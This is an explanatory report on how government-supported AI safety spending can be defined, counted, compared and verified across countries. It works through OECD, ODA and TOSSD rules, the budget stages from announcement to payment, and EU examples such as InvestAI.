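# Measuring and verifying government-supported spending on AI safety across countries

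## Why governments' AI safety spending is hard to compare

AI safety spending funds efforts to understand, test for or reduce harm from artificial intelligence systems. Governments support this work by running institutes that examine new AI models, giving grants to university researchers, providing time on state-owned supercomputers and sharing costs with companies and charities. Ministers announce the sums, and journalists and campaigners compare them. As of November 2026, however, no statistical office or international organisation appears to have published a cross-country series on AI safety spending.

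The closest official estimates cover AI as a whole. In September 2025, the European Commission and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 38 mostly rich countries that writes many of the rules for international statistics, released a method for estimating AI investment. The OECD's *Measuring AI investment* estimates that AI investment across the 27 EU countries was €257 billion in 2023, of which €69 billion was public. It divides this money into skills, research and development, data and equipment, and other intellectual property such as brands and design, with no category for safety. Safety spending can't be separated out by going back to individual projects, because the method starts from national totals and multiplies them by estimated shares, such as AI's share of patents.

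An earlier OECD pilot, *A new approach to measuring government investment in AI-related R&D*, started from individual projects. It searched 13 public funding streams in eight countries and the European Commission, and found almost $3.6 billion of AI-related research funding in 2019. It grouped the projects into five themes, including general techniques, medical applications, and AI's prerequisites and social impact. Again, safety was not a separate theme.

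The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) records only a yes or no for whether the government in each of 24 countries has set up dedicated funding for AI safety research. A government with one small grant programme therefore gets the same "yes" as one with a large national institute. A "no" means that the researchers found no evidence of dedicated funding in the public sources they searched, so a government marked "no" may still have some.

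*The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers* (2024), by the American advocacy group Center for AI Policy, tries to fill the gap by comparing the sums governments have announced for their AI safety institutes. The group converted the totals to dollars, assumed that the EU's budget would last five years because it had no stated duration, and left out France and Japan, which had announced nothing. The United States came last by total, with at most $10 million, but the group called the American figure "middling at best" on a yearly basis. The group took its totals from a think tank, the Centre for Future Generations, whose *The AI Safety Institute Network* omits five countries that had joined the network of institutes but had not yet announced enough detail.

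### Who wants the figure

Governments have asked for better numbers, though in soft terms. In May 2019, ministers adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI, the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, which they last revised in 2024. It recommends that governments consider long-term public investment in research "to spur innovation in trustworthy AI" and encourage "internationally comparable indicators" of AI research, development and deployment. The team behind the OECD's 13-stream pilot cited the investment clause as the mandate for its work.

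The Recommendation does not require governments to report safety spending. It is not legally binding and sets no amount to spend, and its indicators cover AI in general. "Trustworthy AI" is also broader than safe AI. The OECD's guidance on the investment clause gives examples ranging from language processing and methods for training AI systems to transparency and research on legal and ethical effects. A government could therefore claim, with some justification, that a grant for better translation software follows the advice.

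*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023; published in *Science* in May 2024) called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. It argued that the open problems in safety need dedicated research because more computing power alone will not solve them and they are unlikely to resolve themselves as systems become more capable. As evidence of how little safety research existed, it cited an estimate that 1–3% of AI publications were about safety. The share of publications may differ a good deal from the share of money.

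Checking whether a government meets the one-third target requires deciding what belongs in the numerator and the denominator. For the numerator, Bengio and colleagues list research areas that include tests for dangerous capabilities, methods for understanding how models work inside, defences against AI-enabled attacks, and work to reduce bias, which some people would classify as fairness. The list is a research agenda, so it would be little help to an accountant classifying a mixed project.

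The denominator, government spending on AI research, is no easier to measure. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, puts American federal grants for AI-related work at $5.05 billion in 2024, which would make the one-third target for safety about $1.7 billion. But the Department of Health and Human Services gave roughly 42% of the money, and a medical study that uses machine learning to read scans may not be "AI research" in the sense that Bengio and colleagues had in mind. Without that department's grants, the target drops to about $1 billion. The paper's wording adds to the doubt, because it describes the one-third share as "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities". If a budget covered only safety and capabilities, a third for safety would leave twice as much for capabilities. The two amounts are comparable only if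 some of the budget goes to neither, as applied medical work might.

The European Union's goal for AI investment shows how a spending target without a fixed definition can be stretched. Its 2018 plan set a goal of €20 billion a year by 2030. The OECD's *What gets measured gets managed* described this goal as largely met in 2023, based on an estimate of €257 billion, with a range of €220 billion to €294 billion. The estimate is nearly thirteen times the goal, probably more because it counts so broadly than because Europe spends so much. Skills alone, including the pay of computing specialists, make up 41% of it. A one-third target for safety would have the same problem, because the definitions of both its numerator and its denominator could be stretched.

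### Five choices behind a total

Anyone who adds up AI safety spending has to decide whose money counts, which activities count, at what stage of payment to record the spending, how to value it, and who will be able to check the total. People often make these choices without noticing when they copy a number from a press release.

Suppose that a science ministry announces a four-year, £20 million programme on AI safety and cyber resilience. The ministry will provide £12 million in cash, a charitable foundation will provide £5 million, and a state-owned supercomputing centre will provide computing time that would cost £3 million at commercial prices.

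A total that covers only government support would exclude the foundation's £5 million. Published lists often mix private and government money. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), in a passage on efforts to make society more resilient to AI, lists a $25 billion pledge from the OpenAI Foundation alongside British government seed grants worth up to £4 million in all. That is reasonable in a survey of all funders, but only the second figure is government support. Excluding private money also affects how countries rank. According to ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Safety Money Problem*, independent safety work in China has "basically no money", and the country's rules on philanthropy leave the state to lead. China would therefore probably rank higher in a table of government money than in one of all money, since safety researchers in the United States and Britain can also turn to private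 donors.

Spending totals also depend on which activities count as AI safety. Half of the ministry's money pays researchers to test whether AI models can write malicious code. The other half, £6 million, pays for stronger hospital networks, which will resist attackers whether or not they use AI. A narrow definition of AI safety would exclude the hospital spending. British ministers blurred this distinction in October 2026, when they outlined plans for more AI safety funding. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UK Pledges More Funding to Guard Against AI Risks* (2026), their statement referred to resilience to "cyber, biological and emerging AI-enabled threats". How much of such a package is AI safety depends on how broadly the term is defined.

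Timing also makes spending hard to compare. By the end of the first year, the ministry has paid the testing team £1.5 million, and the supercomputing centre has delivered a third of its promised hours, worth £1 million at commercial prices. The rest is still planned or contracted. The OECD identifies this mixture as a main source of noise in AI investment data, which combine money already spent with soft commitments, budget allocations and political plans for several years ahead.

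The value of the computing time is also debatable. A company would have charged £1 million for the hours, but providing them cost the centre £0.4 million in electricity, staff and wear. Both figures are defensible, because the commercial price measures what the researchers gained and the centre's cost measures what the state gave up.

Finally, an outsider tries to confirm the total. The ministry publishes each payment and its recipient, so the £1.5 million in cash is easy to trace, but the supercomputing centre publishes no record of who used its machines.

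| Rule, each on top of the one before | Total |
|---|---|
| Everything in the announcement | £20.0 million |
| Government support only | £15.0 million |
| Testing of AI models only | £9.0 million |
| Cash and computing time delivered in the first year | £2.5 million |
| Computing time at cost instead of commercial price | £1.9 million |
| Amount that published records confirm | £1.5 million |

The largest figure is thirteen times the smallest, yet all six are accurate totals for the same programme. If one government published the first figure and its neighbour, with an identical programme, published the last, the neighbour would look negligent. The final row differs in kind from the others because the researchers still received their computing time, but outsiders have only the government's word for it.

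### Currencies and prices

Government budgets are also hard to compare because they are in different currencies and from different years. A column in Mint, *AI oversight*, called Britain's AI Security Institute the best-funded agency of its kind, with about £66 million a year against $10 million for its American counterpart. At an illustrative exchange rate of $1.30 to the pound, £66 million is $86 million. A purchasing-power rate accounts for what money buys in each country. If goods and services that cost $1 in America cost 70 pence in Britain, the same budget is worth $94 million. The two methods usually differ much more for countries with low wages. Purchasing-power rates are better for comparing spending on salaries, while exchange rates are better for advanced chips, which sell at close to a world price. Inflation also matters. If prices rise 3% a year, £66 million two years from now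 will buy what about £62 million buys today. None of these adjustments could reverse a gap as large as the one in the column. Counting different activities might, since the $10 million covers a single agency and leaves out any safety research that other parts of the American government pay for.

### Comparable figures and verifiable figures

A figure is comparable if everyone who reports it follows the same rules. It is verifiable if someone other than the reporter can recalculate or test it from evidence. A figure can have either quality without the other, though people tend to ask for both together.

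The OECD's 13-stream pilot shows how a figure can be comparable and still hard to verify. The OECD applied the same rule to every agency. A project counts as AI-related if its summary contains one unambiguous term from a list, such as "machine learning", or two ambiguous ones, such as "neural network", which can also refer to a brain. Some agencies cannot open their project databases to the public, so the OECD can send them its code, which their staff run before returning the results. Anyone can inspect the rule, but outsiders cannot read the confidential summaries to check which projects it wrongly included or missed.

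Stanford HAI's researchers work from public procurement databases and similar records, so another team using the same search terms could reproduce much of their result, but their totals for America and Europe are not directly comparable. They count $20.4 billion of American public spending on AI from 2013 to 2024, and about $3.7 billion in the European countries they cover. The American figure includes $15.9 billion of grants, while the European figure includes none because the researchers could not get grant data systematically for Europe. On contracts alone, the totals are $3.9 billion for America and $3.7 billion for Europe.

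American and European data on government AI contracts are hard to compare because they often record different amounts. The American data record obligations, which are the sums an agency is legally committed to pay. Many European entries record the maximum value of a long-term purchasing agreement, and actual purchases may fall well short of it. Stanford HAI therefore presents the two sets of results separately. Each dataset can still be useful alone, for instance to follow one country's contracts over the years, but neither lists spending on safety separately.

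Verifiability seems the more useful of the two qualities to a citizen who wants to know whether a government kept its own promise, since that question involves only one country. A ranking needs both, and they can conflict. The OECD's approach lets agencies take part under a common rule without opening their files. Requiring open files would have let outsiders check more of the results, but perhaps fewer agencies would have taken part.

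## Which money counts as government-supported

The charitable foundation's £5 million was excluded from the ministry's programme because a foundation is not a government. However, in some official statistics, the ministry might be able to report the £5 million as private finance that its own spending attracted, if it could show that the foundation joined because of the public money.

Three statistical systems define government money differently. The national accounts, the framework behind GDP, separate public bodies from private ones. Official development assistance (ODA) measures donor governments' aid to developing countries. Total Official Support for Sustainable Development (TOSSD), a newer and wider measure, also includes some money that never leaves the reporting country. None of these systems was designed for AI, but their rules already deal with state-owned companies, cheap loans,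 guarantees and tax relief.

### Where the state ends

National accountants first determine whether the government controls an organisation, meaning that it can set the organisation's general policy. Owning more than half of the voting shares is enough. Having the right to appoint the board, holding a special share with a veto, or being the dominant customer may also be enough. An organisation that the government does not control is private, even if it gets most of its funding from public grants, as some universities do.

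If the government controls an organisation, the accountants classify it by how it earns its money. It is a public corporation if it sells its output at meaningful prices, and part of general government, alongside ministries and local councils, if it gives its output away or charges very little for it. In the European Union, the dividing line is roughly whether sales cover half of production costs.

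A state-owned supercomputing centre could be a public corporation or part of general government, depending on how much of its costs its sales cover. If it costs €40 million a year to run and earns €25 million by selling time to companies, it covers about 63% of its costs and is a public corporation. If it earns only €15 million because most of its time goes free to researchers, it is part of general government. Published figures for government spending usually include only general government, so they would count the centre's purchases of new chips only in the second case.

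The *TOSSD Reporting Instructions* (International Forum on TOSSD, 2024) set a wider boundary. The forum, a group of governments and international organisations that runs the statistic, defines "officially-supported resources" as those from "official agencies, including state and local governments", their executive agencies, and "public sector corporations". It also includes "private resources mobilised by official interventions" if reporters can demonstrate "a direct causal link" between the intervention and the private resources. The amendments the forum approved in March 2025 did not change this definition (International Forum on TOSSD, 2025).

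Under TOSSD's control test, a corporation is public if the government holds more than half of the voting power, or if a special law lets the government determine its policy or appoint its directors. All of a public corporation's eligible spending counts, wherever the money came from. For example, a state-owned telecoms company that pays for a data centre with customers' payments is an official provider, even if it used no tax money.

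That data centre belongs in a total of the AI spending a government can direct, but not in a total of what taxpayers gave up. Including such spending raises the total far more in countries where the state owns telecoms companies, banks and power firms.

### How much of a loan is support

The OECD's Development Assistance Committee, a group of donor governments, sets the rules for official development assistance (ODA). To count as ODA, money must come from an official body, have the economic development and welfare of developing countries as its main aim, and go to a country on the committee's list or to an approved international organisation. It must also be concessional, meaning on more generous terms than the market's.

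Grants are simple to count, but loans are harder because the borrower pays them back. The committee's answer is the grant element, the share of a loan that the lender in effect gives away:

grant element = (amount lent − present value of repayments) ÷ amount lent

For example, a lower-middle-income country might borrow $100 million interest-free and repay it in one sum after five and a quarter years. The committee discounts repayments from such a country at 7% a year, so the repayment is worth 100 ÷ 1.07^5.25, or about $70 million, on the day of the loan. The grant element is therefore about 30%, and the grant equivalent is about $30 million.

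Donors used to count the whole $100 million loan when they paid it out and subtract repayments when they arrived. Since the 2018 figures, the headline measure of ODA has counted the loan's grant equivalent and ignored repayments. TOSSD's main measure counts the full amount paid out, though the forum also calculates a net version.

| Rule | When the lender pays out | When the borrower repays | Total over the loan's life |
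|---|---|---|---|
| ODA before the change | +$100 million | −$100 million | 0 |
| ODA since the change | +$30 million | 0 | $30 million |
| TOSSD, main measure | +$100 million | 0 | $100 million |

The old ODA rule raised a donor's reported aid in the year it made a loan and lowered it when the loan was repaid. The new rule comes closer to measuring the loan's cost to the lender, but the result depends heavily on the discount rate. For the poorest countries the committee uses 9%, which raises the grant element of the same loan to about 36%. It also requires a grant element of at least 45% for those countries, so the loan would not count as aid. TOSSD reporters apply a flat 5%, which gives a grant element of only 23%. They would label the loan non-concessional, because their threshold is 35%, but would still report all $100 million.

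These differences reflect different purposes. The International Forum on TOSSD describes ODA as a measure of donor effort and TOSSD as a measure of resources for sustainable development. A government that lent $100 million to an AI testing company on soft terms could justify reporting either the full sum, which is what the company can spend, or the grant equivalent, which is what the public gave the company if the discount rate suits the company's risk.

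Donors found it much harder to agree on support for private firms. Their development banks lend to companies in poorer countries and buy shares in them, often on terms close to the market's, so each deal may include little or no gift. In 2018 the committee adopted provisional rules that let donors count either the capital they put into these banks or the banks' loans and share purchases, less the money that came back. Supporters argued that the companies could not have raised the money elsewhere and that donors were taking risks. Opponents replied that buying shares at a fair price is an investment that may make a profit, and that counting it in full alongside grants defeats the purpose of measuring effort. The committee revised the rules in 2023.

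I would side with opponents of counting share purchases if the aim is to compare governments' generosity, but their argument is weaker when the aim is to measure support for AI safety. A government that buys shares in a company that tests AI models may get its money back, but the tests would still take place. Reporting the purchase separately from grants records the support for testing and shows that the government may recover the money.

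### Private money that follows public money

TOSSD reporters list mobilised private finance separately from official money. They need evidence, such as a project document or financial agreement, that official support caused the private contribution. When several official bodies support a project alongside a private funder, each reports a share of the private money to avoid double counting. If the ministry's programme qualified, the ministry and the supercomputing centre would divide the foundation's £5 million in proportion to their own contributions. The ministry, which put in £12 million, would report £4 million, and the centre, which put in £3 million, would report £1 million.

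The rules for investment funds are more complicated, and they can change how countries compare. Imagine a $100 million fund for AI testing companies in East Africa. Country A puts $10 million into the riskiest layer, which takes the first losses. Country B puts $30 million into a safer layer, and private investors supply the other $60 million. TOSSD reporters can choose between two methods of sharing out the private money:

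- Under the OECD's method, half of it goes to the official investors in the riskiest layer and the other half to all official investors in proportion to their stakes. Country A reports $37.5 million and Country B $22.5 million.
- Under the multilateral development banks' method, all of it follows the size of the stakes. Country A reports $15 million and Country B $45 million.

If both countries use the same method, the total is $60 million with either one. But if Country A uses the OECD's method and Country B uses the banks', they report a total of $82.5 million, more than the private investors put in. The forum tells each reporter to use one method throughout and disclose it, and it collects extra data for checking, but it does not require all countries to use the same method.

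It is also hard to prove that public money caused a private investment. An investor may say that it would not have invested without public money, but nobody can observe what it would otherwise have done. Private investors are already eager to fund AI, so a government could easily take credit for money they would have invested anyway.

### Research at home as an international public good

TOSSD has two parts. Pillar I covers resources that cross a border to a developing country. Pillar II covers regional and global spending on international public goods and shared problems, including some spending that stays in the country that pays for it. The forum defines international public goods as goods whose benefits are "non-exclusive and available for all to consume at least in two countries", and gives a stable climate as one example.

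Governments already report a good deal of domestic spending this way. In the 2022 round, which covered 2021 activities, members of the Development Assistance Committee added about $37 billion under Pillar II to what they had reported to the OECD's aid database. This total covers more than research. According to the International TOSSD Task Force's *Reporting issues emerging from the 2022 data collection on 2021 activities* (2023), the additions were concentrated in renewable energy, medical and environmental research, and migration, including the cost of supporting refugees in donor countries.

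The total is also incomplete. Norway began to include research and development that year, while Germany did not report to TOSSD. The European Investment Bank, which had reported $22.1 billion of Pillar II commitments for 2020, could not supply its Pillar II data in time. A change in the total from one year to the next may therefore reflect changes in reporting more than changes in spending.

The forum has since divided Pillar II in two, a split the steering group approved in May 2024, according to the International Forum on TOSSD's *Refining TOSSD definitions and reporting methods* (2025). Pillar II.A covers issues specific to developing countries, such as research on neglected tropical diseases, and Pillar II.B covers global issues, such as energy research. AI safety research would normally fall under II.B.

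To qualify, domestic research must either be basic research or have a subject that relates to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals and is potentially applicable in more than one country, including at least one developing country. The funder must also have an open-access policy for publications and data. Research to develop new products must meet further conditions, which the funder can satisfy by putting the results in the public domain or licensing them to more than one manufacturer.

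Much AI safety research could meet these conditions. Studies of the internal workings of AI models may count as basic research. A published method for detecting dangerous capabilities is as usable in Nairobi as in London, and people in both cities often use the same models. The forum also accepts early-warning systems for pandemics, even when they operate in a rich country, because they can prevent harm from spreading abroad. A government could argue that testing an AI model before its worldwide release can also prevent harm abroad.

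The criteria for Pillar II have also become less strict. Spending once had to bring "substantial" benefits to developing countries, unless it involved direct co-operation with them. The International Forum on TOSSD's *Delineation of Pillar II in TOSSD* (2024) records the decision to delete "substantial", so a benefit of any size may now be enough.

One argument against including AI safety is that the goals, which governments adopted in 2015, do not mention AI. The forum has faced a similar problem with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which promotes the peaceful use of nuclear technology and checks that countries do not divert it to weapons. In March 2025 the forum's secretariat advised against counting core contributions to the agency for now, partly because the goals do not mention nuclear energy. Members asked for a broader analysis, including whether the agency's work contributes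 to safe societies. They discussed the question in March 2026, according to SESRIC (2026), a statistics and training centre for Islamic countries that belongs to the forum.

The parallel is imperfect, because core funding for an agency pays for everything it does, while a research grant has a specific subject. The goals also include a target to enhance scientific research, so AI safety research is easier to link to them than the nuclear agency's work is. If no target fits, a government can cite one of the 17 broad goals and explain the connection. Even so, about a fifth of Pillar II money in the 2021 data had no goal attached, according to the International TOSSD Task Force.

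Secrecy is a more serious obstacle. Government institutes test some models under confidentiality agreements, and they may withhold results that would help an attacker. Such work adds little to public knowledge, and repeating standard tests on each new model may not be research at all. The government could still claim that safer models benefit everyone, but outsiders would struggle to check this. The forum also excludes investments that overwhelmingly benefit a country's own population, which probably rules out the stronger hospital networks in the ministry's programme.

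Openly published AI safety research would therefore probably qualify, and confidential testing probably would not. The reporting government first decides what qualifies, and the secretariat of the International Forum on TOSSD can question its decision. Even if every government reported its research, readers could not easily find the AI safety share, because TOSSD has no standard label for it. The forum has planned to explore whether Pillar II could help track domestic spending on climate action. Tracking climate spending this way would be a useful precedent for AI safety.

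### Five AI cases

The differences between the systems are easiest to see with specific sums. Suppose that a rich country supports AI in five ways in one year:

- A ministry spends $50 million on an AI safety institute.
- A state-owned company, which covers its costs from sales, builds a $400 million data centre.
- The government guarantees half of a bank's $100 million loan to an AI company, and the company repays the loan in full.
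- A sovereign wealth fund, which invests money on the state's behalf, buys $200 million of shares in an AI company at the market price.
- Companies receive $30 million in tax credits for AI research, payable in cash if they owe too little tax.

The table shows what each system would record if all five took place at home. The last column shows how TOSSD would treat similar support for projects in a developing country, assuming they met its sustainability rules.

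| Case | ODA | General government spending | TOSSD, at home | TOSSD, in a developing country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety institute | 0 | $50 million | Up to $50 million | $50 million |
| State-owned firm's data centre | 0 | 0 | Probably 0 | $400 million |
| Guarantee never called | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 paid out; $50 million or $100 million of private finance mobilised |
| Sovereign fund's shares | 0 | 0 | Probably 0 | $200 million |
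| Tax credit | 0 | $30 million | 0 | 0 |

Official development assistance (ODA) is zero throughout because none of the money goes to a developing country or has development there as its main aim. Donors can count research done at home as ODA only if it deals directly and primarily with the problems of developing countries, which general AI safety research does not.

General government spending excludes the data centre because a public corporation owns it, but figures for the whole public sector would include it. TOSSD counts the company as an official provider but would probably exclude a commercial data centre that mainly serves domestic customers.

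The amount counted for the guarantee can depend heavily on the method. National accountants usually record nothing for a single large guarantee until the lender claims on it, although they record expected losses on large batches of similar small ones. But the government has already taken on a risk of $50 million, and its promise may have persuaded the bank to lend. For a similar project in a developing country, the OECD's method would credit the government with mobilising the whole $100 million loan. The development banks' method subtracts the guarantor's exposure when the guarantee covers commercial risk, which leaves $50 million.

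National accountants do not count a government's purchase of shares at the market price as spending, because the government has exchanged cash for an asset of equal value. They do count a payment to rescue a failing company if there is no realistic prospect of a return. TOSSD reporters record the full amount paid for shares bought in a developing country, and list any later sale as money flowing back.

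The tax credit counts as government spending because companies can receive it in cash. If it could only reduce their tax bills, national accountants would record it as lower revenue instead. The forum excludes tax relief from Pillar II but accepts subsidies, so a government could raise its TOSSD figure by replacing an AI research tax credit with a subsidy of the same size, if the research qualified. TOSSD figures would therefore understate support from countries that prefer to fund research through the tax system.

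A definition that covers everything a government provides, controls or underwrites would include all five cases, which total $730 million if the guarantee is counted as the $50 million at risk. General government spending is $80 million, and most of the difference is a data centre that customers paid for and shares that the state can sell.

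## The stages between an announcement and a payment

The five AI cases assumed that the government built the data centre, bought the shares and paid the tax credits within the year. Most sums that governments publish for AI date from an earlier stage. A minister can announce money years before anyone receives it, and some of it may never be paid.

Public money usually passes through seven stages. Countries use different names for them and sometimes merge two, but the order is much the same. Suppose a prime minister promises €1 billion for AI safety over five years. The table follows the promise to the end of its first year.

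| Stage | What happens | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Political target | A leader names an amount that the government hopes to spend or attract | €1,000 million |
| Multi-year plan | A ministry divides the public part among programmes and years | €400 million |
| Budget ceiling | A law sets the most that the programmes may spend over the five years | €350 million |
| Appropriation | Parliament permits spending for one year | €60 million |
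| Commitment (in America, an obligation) | Officials sign grants and contracts that bind the government | €45 million |
| Disbursement | The treasury pays the recipients | €20 million |
| Spending by the final recipient | Laboratories pay their staff and suppliers | €12 million |

The largest fall comes first, because the prime minister's figure included €600 million expected from companies, which a government can encourage but not require to spend. The ministry's plan covers the other €400 million, and the finance minister cuts €50 million from it before the law passes.

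The amount next falls from €350 million to €60 million, mostly because parliament has yet to vote on four more annual budgets. The ministry then finds too few good applicants and signs grants worth only €45 million. It pays these in instalments over three years, starting with €20 million, and the laboratories spend €12 million of that while they are still hiring.

Some of these falls are losses and others are only delays. Following the same grants until they end is therefore a fairer test than comparing the first year's payments with the five-year ceiling, which would make it look as if the government had broken 94% of its promise. If the ministry eventually pays €42 million of the €45 million it signed for in the first year, because a few projects close early, it has honoured those grants almost in full.

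The same money can also appear more than once. Of the €400 million in the plan, €150 million was already in the research budget before the prime minister spoke, so the plan adds at most €250 million. Adding the whole plan to the old research budget would count the €150 million twice. In the second year, a minister might announce a "new" €60 million call for proposals that comes out of the same ceiling.

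Transfers between public bodies cause another kind of double counting. If the ministry gives €10 million of its €45 million to a research council, which passes €9 million on to universities, the two bodies' lists of grants add up to €54 million. National accountants remove such transfers when they add up a government's spending, but people who compile totals from press releases rarely can.

The European Union adds another layer of government. Warso and Keseru (2026) explain in *From Frameworks to Factories* that the EU's pandemic recovery fund pays national treasuries when they reach agreed milestones, rather than paying for specific projects. The EU may therefore record a payment as complete before a national government has spent anything on AI, and both may later claim the same project.

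### How much arrives

The gap between plans and payments can be very large. In 2018 the European Commission, the EU's executive, envisaged €1.5 billion for facilities where companies can test AI products in realistic conditions. When the European Court of Auditors (2024) examined the scheme, the Commission had committed €110.8 million to four facilities, about 7% of that sum. It had not yet asked for proposals for several other facilities that the law mentions, including ones for finance and transport.

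An EU investment fund for young technology companies fell behind for a different reason. By the end of 2022, it had paid out only €25 million, or 2%, of the €1.16 billion it had for 2021 and 2022 from Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme. The Commission blamed a difficult start and restructured the fund. The share rose to 14% in 2023, so at least some of the shortfall was a delay.

The amount of the fund's support for AI depends heavily on the stage at which it is counted. The auditors put equity payments to AI companies at about €95 million by the end of 2023, including a preliminary figure for that year. The Commission told them that it had committed €259.2 million. In its published reply, the European Commission (2024) gave a figure of more than €440 million for 2021 to 2023. That figure covers grants as well as share purchases, and includes investments that the Commission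 had proposed but not necessarily made.

A scheme with a low percentage paid out can still be on schedule. The auditors also examined a pilot scheme for AI and blockchain companies, in which a €100 million EU guarantee was meant to bring total investment to about €1.3 billion over ten years. By the end of 2022, the third year, companies had received around €394 million, or 30% of the total, which is about what a steady pace would produce. However, roughly half of the 20 companies in the auditors' sample were based outside the EU, so the €394 million figure would overstate investment in European AI.

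### The €200 billion of InvestAI

The most quoted European figure for AI investment is a political target. In February 2025, at a summit in Paris, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen launched InvestAI, an initiative to "mobilise" €200 billion for AI. Governments use "mobilise" for money they hope to attract as well as money they will spend. She said a group of companies and investors had pledged €150 billion and the EU would "top up" this with €50 billion.

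The €150 billion is private money. More than 60 companies, including Airbus and Volkswagen, are behind the pledge (Fortune, 2025). *Private Investors are Steering Europe's AI Race* (Warso, 2026) lists the American firms Blackstone and KKR among the investors. The investors promised the money over five years on condition that Europe simplify its rules for AI. None of it is government-supported unless a government later guarantees or shares in a particular investment.

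Some of the pledged money might have been invested without InvestAI. Warso notes that venture capital for European AI companies rose from just over $10 billion in 2024 to about $17.5 billion in 2025, and asks whether the investors had planned to spend the money anyway. Her figures don't show whether they had. The pledge works out at €30 billion a year, nearly twice what venture capitalists invested in 2025, so it must either include other spending, such as data centres, or depend on venture capital growing much faster.

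It will also be hard to tell whether the investors keep their word. In two earlier partnerships, on robotics and big data, industry was supposed to invest €4.1 billion alongside EU research grants. Both sides reported that industry had invested €4.8 billion. The European Court of Auditors could not establish whether these estimates were reliable, because they came from an anonymised survey.

The €50 billion is public money, but much of it is not new. The European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025) stated that the initial funding would come from existing programmes, including Horizon Europe and the Digital Europe Programme, which pays for computing facilities and digital skills. Member states could add money from their regional development funds. BusinessDay, a Nigerian newspaper, missed that the initial funding was not new and reported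 that Europe would invest "an additional 50 billion euros".

Warso criticises the Commission for assembling large headline numbers by repackaging money that lawmakers approved earlier. She explains that it does this because the EU sets its budget for seven years at a time, and within that period the Commission can only move existing money around. She accepts that moving money towards AI is a real change of policy, but it does not raise the total that European governments spend. She also suspects that the €50 billion includes contributions from member states, but neither the speech nor the press release made this clear.

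By June 2026 little of the sum had reached a later stage. The announcement included a €20 billion fund for very large AI computing centres, but Warso and Keseru found that the fund's legal and financial structure was still unsettled. The Commission and the EU's public investment bank had signed a memorandum on paying for the centres without setting any amounts. The €20 billion may not be wholly public, since the Commission planned to use the EU budget to reduce the risk for other investors in the fund. The most definite related figure is a legal ceiling of €4.12 billion on the EU's whole contribution to its supercomputing body, including older projects.

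Some of the same EU money supports financial guarantees, which create a much wider gap between targets and payments. InvestEU, one of the programmes behind InvestAI, promises to cover some of the losses of public banks and other lenders so that they can lend more. The public backers of an EU fund for fast-growing technology companies, which has AI among its priorities, have committed €1.25 billion. They aim to raise €15 billion and project investment of up to €80 billion, 64 times their commitment.

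Mobilisation targets have some value, since a government that reported only its own payments would leave out private money it worked to attract. But adding the hoped-for private money to the public money hides which part the government controls. TOSSD avoids this by listing public and private money separately.

The missing time period also makes InvestAI look larger compared with earlier goals. The EU's 2018 goal was €20 billion a year for a decade, or €200 billion in total. Warso and Keseru call InvestAI's €200 billion a tenfold increase on that goal, but they compare it with the figure for a single year. If InvestAI lasts five years, as the private pledge does, it amounts to €40 billion a year, double the earlier goal.

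### The repeated €1 billion

The figure of €1 billion recurs in the European Commission's announcements on AI funding. In December 2018, the Commission said it aimed to invest at least €1 billion a year in AI from 2021 to 2027, mainly through Horizon Europe and Digital Europe. In October 2025, it launched Apply AI, a strategy to help companies and public services use the technology, with about €1 billion of public investment. The trade association techUK noted that the money would come mainly from the same two programmes. In April 2026, marking a year of its wider AI plan, the Commission announced that Apply AI had "€1 billion in funding calls already earmarked", in a statement reproduced in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Continent Action Plan delivers major milestones*.

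Warso objects that the Commission presented the sum as a new milestone eight years after setting it as an aim. She is right that nobody should add the figures together. The 2018 aim implies €7 billion over seven years. Adding the two Apply AI announcements would bring the total to €9 billion, but both describe the same €1 billion, which comes mainly from the programmes that were supposed to supply the €7 billion.

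The 2018 and 2026 figures, however, refer to different promises. The 2018 figure was an annual amount for AI in general, while the 2026 figure is a single amount for helping people use AI. The 2026 promise is also at a later stage, since the Commission had moved from an aim to specific calls for proposals, but it is still some way from a payment. The Brussels Times' *EU marks AI plan progress, from gigafactory ambitions to streamlined rules* reported the calls as worth "up to" €1 billion, and officials may not find enough good projects to use it all.

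Warso also compares the €1 billion with €64 billion of annual public spending on AI in the EU, a figure she gets by excluding research from the OECD's estimate. This makes the Commission's contribution look tiny, but the €64 billion includes much of the ordinary cost of employing people with computing skills. Comparing the Commission's contribution with other grant programmes for AI adoption would be fairer.

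The European Court of Auditors and the European Commission disagree about whether the EU met its 2018 aim, which implied €2 billion for 2021 and 2022. The auditors found €1.4 billion, a shortfall of €0.6 billion. The Commission replied that it had mobilised more than €3 billion and had therefore exceeded its aim.

Part of the difference arises because the auditors and the Commission counted money at different stages. The auditors counted the EU's contribution to signed grants. They call this "actual spending", although a signed grant is a commitment that the EU may pay out over several years. The Commission counted money in calls for proposals, which invite researchers to apply. The gap between the two was unusually wide in 2021 because the EU adopted Horizon Europe only in April and published its first main work programme in June, so officials signed very few AI grants that year.

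The auditors and the Commission also identified AI projects differently. The auditors searched project titles for terms such as "machine learning", while the Commission used its own labels, which record the use of AI in every part of Horizon Europe. A project to detect crop disease with machine learning would probably appear in the Commission's total even if its title mentioned only crops. An outsider would need both lists of projects to tell how much of the €1.6 billion gap comes from the difference in stage and how much from the difference in how projects were identified.

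Both accounts are consistent with a slow start followed by higher spending. In October 2025 the European Commission (2025) announced plans to double Horizon Europe's annual AI investment to more than €3 billion. By the Commission's count, that implies Horizon Europe alone was investing roughly €1.5 billion a year in AI at the time, well above the 2018 aim. The €1 billion for Apply AI was therefore less than the programme's AI investment in a single year.

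Other announcements overlap too. In January 2024 the Commission presented a package for AI start-ups worth around €4 billion. It consists of:

- €2.1 billion from the Commission and member states for supercomputers and related services
- €100 million of support for start-ups through InvestEU, which the Commission expected to attract another €1 billion
- an estimated €500 million from Horizon Europe and Digital Europe for new uses of generative AI, which produces text, images and other content
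- around €100 million, mostly from member states, for work on languages and digital models of cities

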